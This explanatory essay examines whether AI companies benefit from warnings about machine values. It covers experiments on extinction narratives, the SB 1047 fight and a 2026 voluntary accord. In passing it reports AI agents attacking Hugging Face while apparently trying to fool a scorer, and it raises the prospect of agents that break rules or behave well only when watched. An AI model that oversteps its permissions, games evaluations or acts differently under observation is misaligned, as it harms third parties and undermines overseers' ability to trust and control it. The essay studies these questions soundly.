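A higher estimate would be supported if agents stopped breaking rules once their tasks were possible and their instructions allowed them to give up, since the flawed test would then explain most of the rule-breaking. It would also be supported if companies could predict before training how a model would behave afterwards, as Zhang and colleagues have begun trying to do, or if unauthorised actions became rarer as agents became more capable.

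Other findings would support a lower one. The most worrying would be that agents broke rules on ordinary, well-specified work, or behaved well only when they appeared to be watched. If a public owner tested its systems for years and still had the same trouble, that would be strong evidence that commercial haste was not the cause.

After the July attack, METR asked companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to investigate the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out which "motives" lay behind the behaviour and how training produced them, which the August report couldn't cover. Companies still hold much of the evidence about whether they control their AI systems, but OpenAI has since announced a pilot programme that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations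 access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo may study only the models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons.

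## Whether talk of machine values serves the companies that build AI

AI companies hold much of the evidence about how their systems behave, and their executives also do a good deal of the talking about how dangerous those systems could become. Car makers rarely announce that next year's model might kill everyone. Critics have therefore asked what AI companies gain from such talk, and have given five answers:

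- **Advertising.** Investors and customers will want a machine that is powerful enough to end the world.
- **Distraction.** People who worry about a future superintelligence pay less attention to the harm that existing products do.
- **Blame.** If a machine has goals of its own, the public blames the machine instead of the firm.
- **Exclusion.** If AI is dangerous, governments should let only a few careful companies build it.
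- **Product development.** Companies get credit for protecting humanity while doing research that mostly makes their chatbots easier to sell.

Each of these is a claim about what talk of machine values does, and each needs its own evidence. A company could easily profit from such talk as advertising, for example, without distracting anybody.

### The argument to end all other arguments

In a 2025 chapter, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" because the goal is so vague and grand that people put it ahead of everything else. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate costs of AI by saying that people aren't set up to solve climate change anyway. The reasoning is that if AGI has the best chance of solving it, the world needs more data centres. Unlike people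 who sold earlier technical fixes, those promoting AGI don't have to show how it would work.

AI Now thinks this promise keeps investors paying. Developers have improved AI largely by using more data and computing power, which favours the few firms that already have plenty of both. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a programme that made a similar promise, partly because it feared Japan would dominate AI. The programme failed to meet even its own goals.

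So far this is a complaint about optimists, much like Morozov's. But AI Now adds that the people most afraid of AGI have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry, because they describe AI as all-powerful and encourage talk of an arms race with China. In *The Artificiality of Alignment*, Jessica Dai, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, similarly calls the extinction argument "critihype", a word for criticism that inflates whatever it criticises. She suggests, in what she admits is a cynical reading, that Sam Altman's international tour to discuss AI policy was an advertisement for using AI.

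Investment rose along with the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues report that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion. They find no evidence that the warnings caused the growth, and think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both. ChatGPT probably does explain most of the growth, but the warnings may have contributed some.

The advertising charge also fits the premise that AI will be powerful much better than the premise that it may have bad goals. Customers may well be impressed to hear that a system is powerful, but they don't buy software because it might not follow their instructions. Optimists already say that AI will be powerful, and people who warn about its values add the less marketable claim that its goals may be bad.

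AI's power can be promoted without mentioning its danger. In September 2026, for example, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The White House meant the new term to capture the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

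Some critics also think the power is imaginary. AI Now cites a survey in which 76 per cent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the Journal of Cyber Policy, describes AGI in its subtitle as an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". If AGI is an illusion, the premise about AI's influence is seriously weakened, whoever profits from it. But that claim is a forecast, and a system far from AGI can still do damage, as one did at Hugging Face.

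In Tech Policy Press' *Most researchers do not believe AGI is imminent*, a co-author of *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* urges policymakers to be doubly suspicious when companies champion policies that treat AGI as if it were necessarily in the public interest. This advice depends less on the forecast, because policymakers could follow it even if AGI arrived next year.

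### Does fear of extinction distract people?

The distraction charge is the best known of the five. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in Nature that complained that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and asked for serious discussion of actual risks instead.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

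The researchers randomly assigned people to read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how big its impact would be.

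The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines, in points on the rating scale, compared with seeing no headlines.

| What people rated | Scale | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
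| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. The only result that looks like distraction is the drop of 0.42 in the second study. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and they adjusted their figures because testing that many will produce some effects by chance. After the adjustment, the drop had a P value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. It didn't reappear in the larger third study, so it may well have been due to chance.

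People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm. The extinction headlines raised concern about immediate harm in the first study, but the effect shrank in the third and was no longer significant. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, therefore overstates the evidence when it takes the experiments to show that one worry about AI usually goes with another.

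Participants read five headlines and answered straight away, so the experiments can't show the effect of years of alarming news. By 2024, many people in the control group had presumably heard the warnings already. Participants could also rate both dangers at 8 out of 10 without giving anything up. But a legislator who spends the spring on a bill about catastrophic risk has less time for one about biased hiring software, and a foundation can't give the same dollar to two charities. Hoes and Gilardi studied neither legislators nor funders, the people critics mostly have in mind.

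In Swoboda and colleagues' version of the distraction argument, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to steer their laws the same way. They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

They agree that AI executives are prominent in the debate, but tobacco and energy executives were also prominent in debates about their industries, and they usually played risks down. Companies also respond to present harms that embarrass them. In February 2024 Google took its Gemini image generator offline after it produced inaccurate and biased pictures. That year California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills about deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk.

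They conclude that the charge is largely unsupported but allow that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data helps with present harms but might do nothing to prevent extinction.

One of the seven authors works for a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, so they aren't neutral, but anyone can check the examples. The examples show that present harms still get attention, but not how much more they would have got if nobody had mentioned extinction, which a critic needs to know. Whether AI safety has taken money from work on algorithmic bias depends on what funders would otherwise have spent it on. If they would have spent it on pandemic research, work on algorithmic bias hasn't lost any funding.

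Warnings about extinction may not even hold people's attention very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for organisations that want the public more involved, argue that such warnings haven't produced lasting public action. They find that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, a company that wanted to distract the public could find a better subject. But AI companies may still benefit if their critics waste effort on a message that doesn't lead to lasting action.

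### Who gets the blame

Dai argues that the warning "AI might kill us all if it becomes too powerful" leaves out other conditions. People would also have to choose to hand important decisions to algorithms and give them access to things like the power grid, and companies make money from encouraging those choices. A critic can add that news about "rogue agents" makes the agents' owner sound like a bystander.

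But owners are usually still responsible when something they own has a will of its own. In English and American law, someone who keeps a tiger is generally liable if it escapes and hurts a neighbour, however careful she was, because tigers are known to act on their own impulses. If people came to believe that AI systems act on their own goals, they might demand stricter rules for owners.

Officials responding to the incidents of 2026 have so far focused more on the companies than on their AI systems. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, is investigating several leading AI companies. A new federal task force is also considering how existing liability laws might apply to them.

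The public may be easier to mislead than the FTC. Researchers could test this by giving people two accounts of the same attack, one about what the agents did and one about what the company did, and asking who should pay for the damage.

### Alignment that customers will pay for

Dai's main argument is that alignment work at OpenAI and Anthropic often becomes "product development in disguise" because of the need to make money, which she calls a "financial sidequest". Alignment researchers there train chatbots on ratings of rival answers, and Dai points out that businesses were using focus groups for much the same purpose long before anyone worried about superintelligence. It is also easier to choose values that make a chatbot useful to everyone than values that would prevent a catastrophe.

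She also thinks these methods produce chatbots that sound good without necessarily being good. She asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. They described "Mei Ling" and "Mei Chen", both shy, studious and diligent. Neither chatbot used a slur, but both evidently kept the stereotype. Some of the principles Anthropic used to train Claude also reward appearances, since they favor the answer that *implies* that the system wants only the good of humanity.

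Dai doubts it is a coincidence that the main directions in alignment research are so well suited to building better products. She doesn't accuse the researchers of bad faith or want them to stop.

The coincidence is real, but it doesn't show that the research is useless. Better brakes still work even if they also help a car maker sell more cars. Dai's suspicion is more worrying for research without customer demand, such as the work of OpenAI's disbanded superintelligence team. However, the study of cheating and deception that MacDiarmid and colleagues published at Anthropic seems unlikely to help sell a product. So Dai's description fits some alignment research very well and some hardly at all.

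Dai's point about appearances seems stronger now than when she made it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool a scorer, which is roughly what one would fear from systems trained to look good to a judge. But the attack also supports the premise that AI systems don't get good goals by default. Although Dai distrusts talk of extinction, her point is one of the better reasons to think a powerful AI's values matter.

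### The fight over a California bill

Companies' records on regulation are a better guide to their interests than their speeches. In 2024 a California state senator, Scott Wiener, introduced a bill called SB 1047, which took the danger of catastrophe seriously and would have cost the companies something. Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger*, lists what it would have required from anyone building a model that cost more than $100 million to train:

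- safety tests, and limits on any significant risks they revealed;
- a way to shut the model down completely;
- a written safety plan;
- an outside audit every year;
- reports of safety incidents to the state's attorney general, who could seek penalties.

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, but much of the technology industry didn't. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, wrote that it would hinder innovation and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called its requirements premature and asked Newsom to veto the bill.

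OpenAI's opposition is the most revealing, because Altman had often asked for regulation. In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) supported developing AI safely but said the federal government should regulate the most advanced models. It suggested that states could address problems like bias in hiring and deepfakes.

OpenAI was asking a state to leave catastrophic risk alone and work on present harms, which is nearly the opposite of what the distraction charge predicts. Perhaps the company would have favored whatever law wasn't under consideration, but in that case it was avoiding regulation, and its theory about the future of humanity had little to do with its position.

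Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports. Former employees wrote in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) that they had joined OpenAI to make powerful systems safe. They also said that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once it was proposed, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill*.

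Anthropic behaved differently. It objected to an early version of the bill, partly because it would have let the attorney general sue a company for negligence before any disaster had happened. Wiener then dropped a proposed regulator and a criminal penalty from the bill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wasn't certain but told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh" its costs. Newsom vetoed it anyway, because he worried about the burden on California's companies and thought it wrong to focus on the biggest models when smaller ones could be just as disruptive.

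The fight over SB 1047 also tested the charge of exclusion. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that the bill would hurt smaller developers, who were already at a disadvantage to the giants. But OpenAI opposed the bill, which it should have welcomed if the bill had been likely to give the giants a monopoly. *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, a post on LessWrong, invites people who had predicted a monopoly to retract that prediction.

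OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is good evidence against the claim that talk of machine values serves AI companies, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a rule can hurt a large company while hurting its small rivals more. Suppose a team of compliance staff costs $5 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would hardly notice, but a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend a quarter of its revenue on the team. SB 1047 largely avoided this problem by applying only to models that were very expensive to train.

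### Slowdowns, state laws and a voluntary accord

The companies' positions had changed substantially by September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development after an Anthropic engineer resigned and called for a pause. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile blog post, adds that Amodei wanted outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, that OpenAI dropped its opposition to California safety bills, and that the companies demanded binding federal oversight.

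On 29 September executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and appoint a board committee to make sure problems are fixed. The accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no agency to supervise it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

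AI Central thinks the companies got what they wanted. The signatories agreed that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time. If Congress did so, the signatories would have written rules they already follow, while smaller competitors would have to hire auditors and safety teams from scratch. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that work as a "moat" against competitors.

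AI companies could use talk of machine values to secure rules that protect them from competitors, but the accord is weak evidence that they have, because nobody is required to follow it. AI Central also says that the accord asks for less than any signatory had publicly demanded, but its examples come only from Anthropic and OpenAI. Those two may have signed because they preferred a weak agreement, or because it was the only one on offer and refusing the president would have hurt them.

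The charge of exclusion becomes impossible to test if critics count both opposing a law and asking for one as proof of self-interest. They need to say in advance which rules would help the biggest companies. Fixed costs that every developer must pay would help those companies, while duties that apply only above $100 million probably would not. A slowdown is harder to classify because it would cost the leaders revenue but, if it applied to everyone, would also protect their lead.

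Many people in the industry profit when there is little alarm about AI. The Los Angeles Times reported that founders and investors in San Francisco were celebrating the government's hands-off approach, which they expected to raise profits for companies selling AI for defence and security. Andreessen Horowitz had organised many of the week's events. But David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the paper that self-policing was "no substitute for hard law" and that companies now release new generations of models only weeks apart.

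### When a warning costs money

A company's warnings about AI serve its commercial interests when it says that its product will be enormously powerful, that a careful firm should build it before a careless one does, or that China must not get it first. Research that makes a chatbot more reliable and standards the company already meets also serve those interests. The warnings conflict with profit when acting on them would mean accepting liability or compulsory audits, publishing embarrassing incidents, or, above all, stopping. In 2024 OpenAI praised the aim of SB 1047 but fought the bill, which is close to what a critic would expect. Its calls for binding rules in 2026 fit the criticism less well, but a company risks little by calling for rules that the president has rejected. Its conduct when Congress considers a particular bill will be better evidence.

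The companies' interests do not determine whether the warnings are true. Sunscreen companies profit from the fear of skin cancer, which sun exposure does cause. Tobacco companies had the opposite interest and denied a real danger for decades. An AI company has reasons both to stress danger and to play it down, because it wants investors to believe that its systems are powerful and customers to believe that they are safe.

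Readers can allow for a company's self-interest by asking how much a warning hurts the company. A warning that the company would have given whether or not the danger was real is no evidence of danger. OpenAI's admission that its agents had attacked Hugging Face is much better evidence, because it publicized that the company's product doesn't follow instructions, though OpenAI may have had little choice. Anthropic's lukewarm support for SB 1047 is also some evidence, because the bill would have bound Anthropic too.
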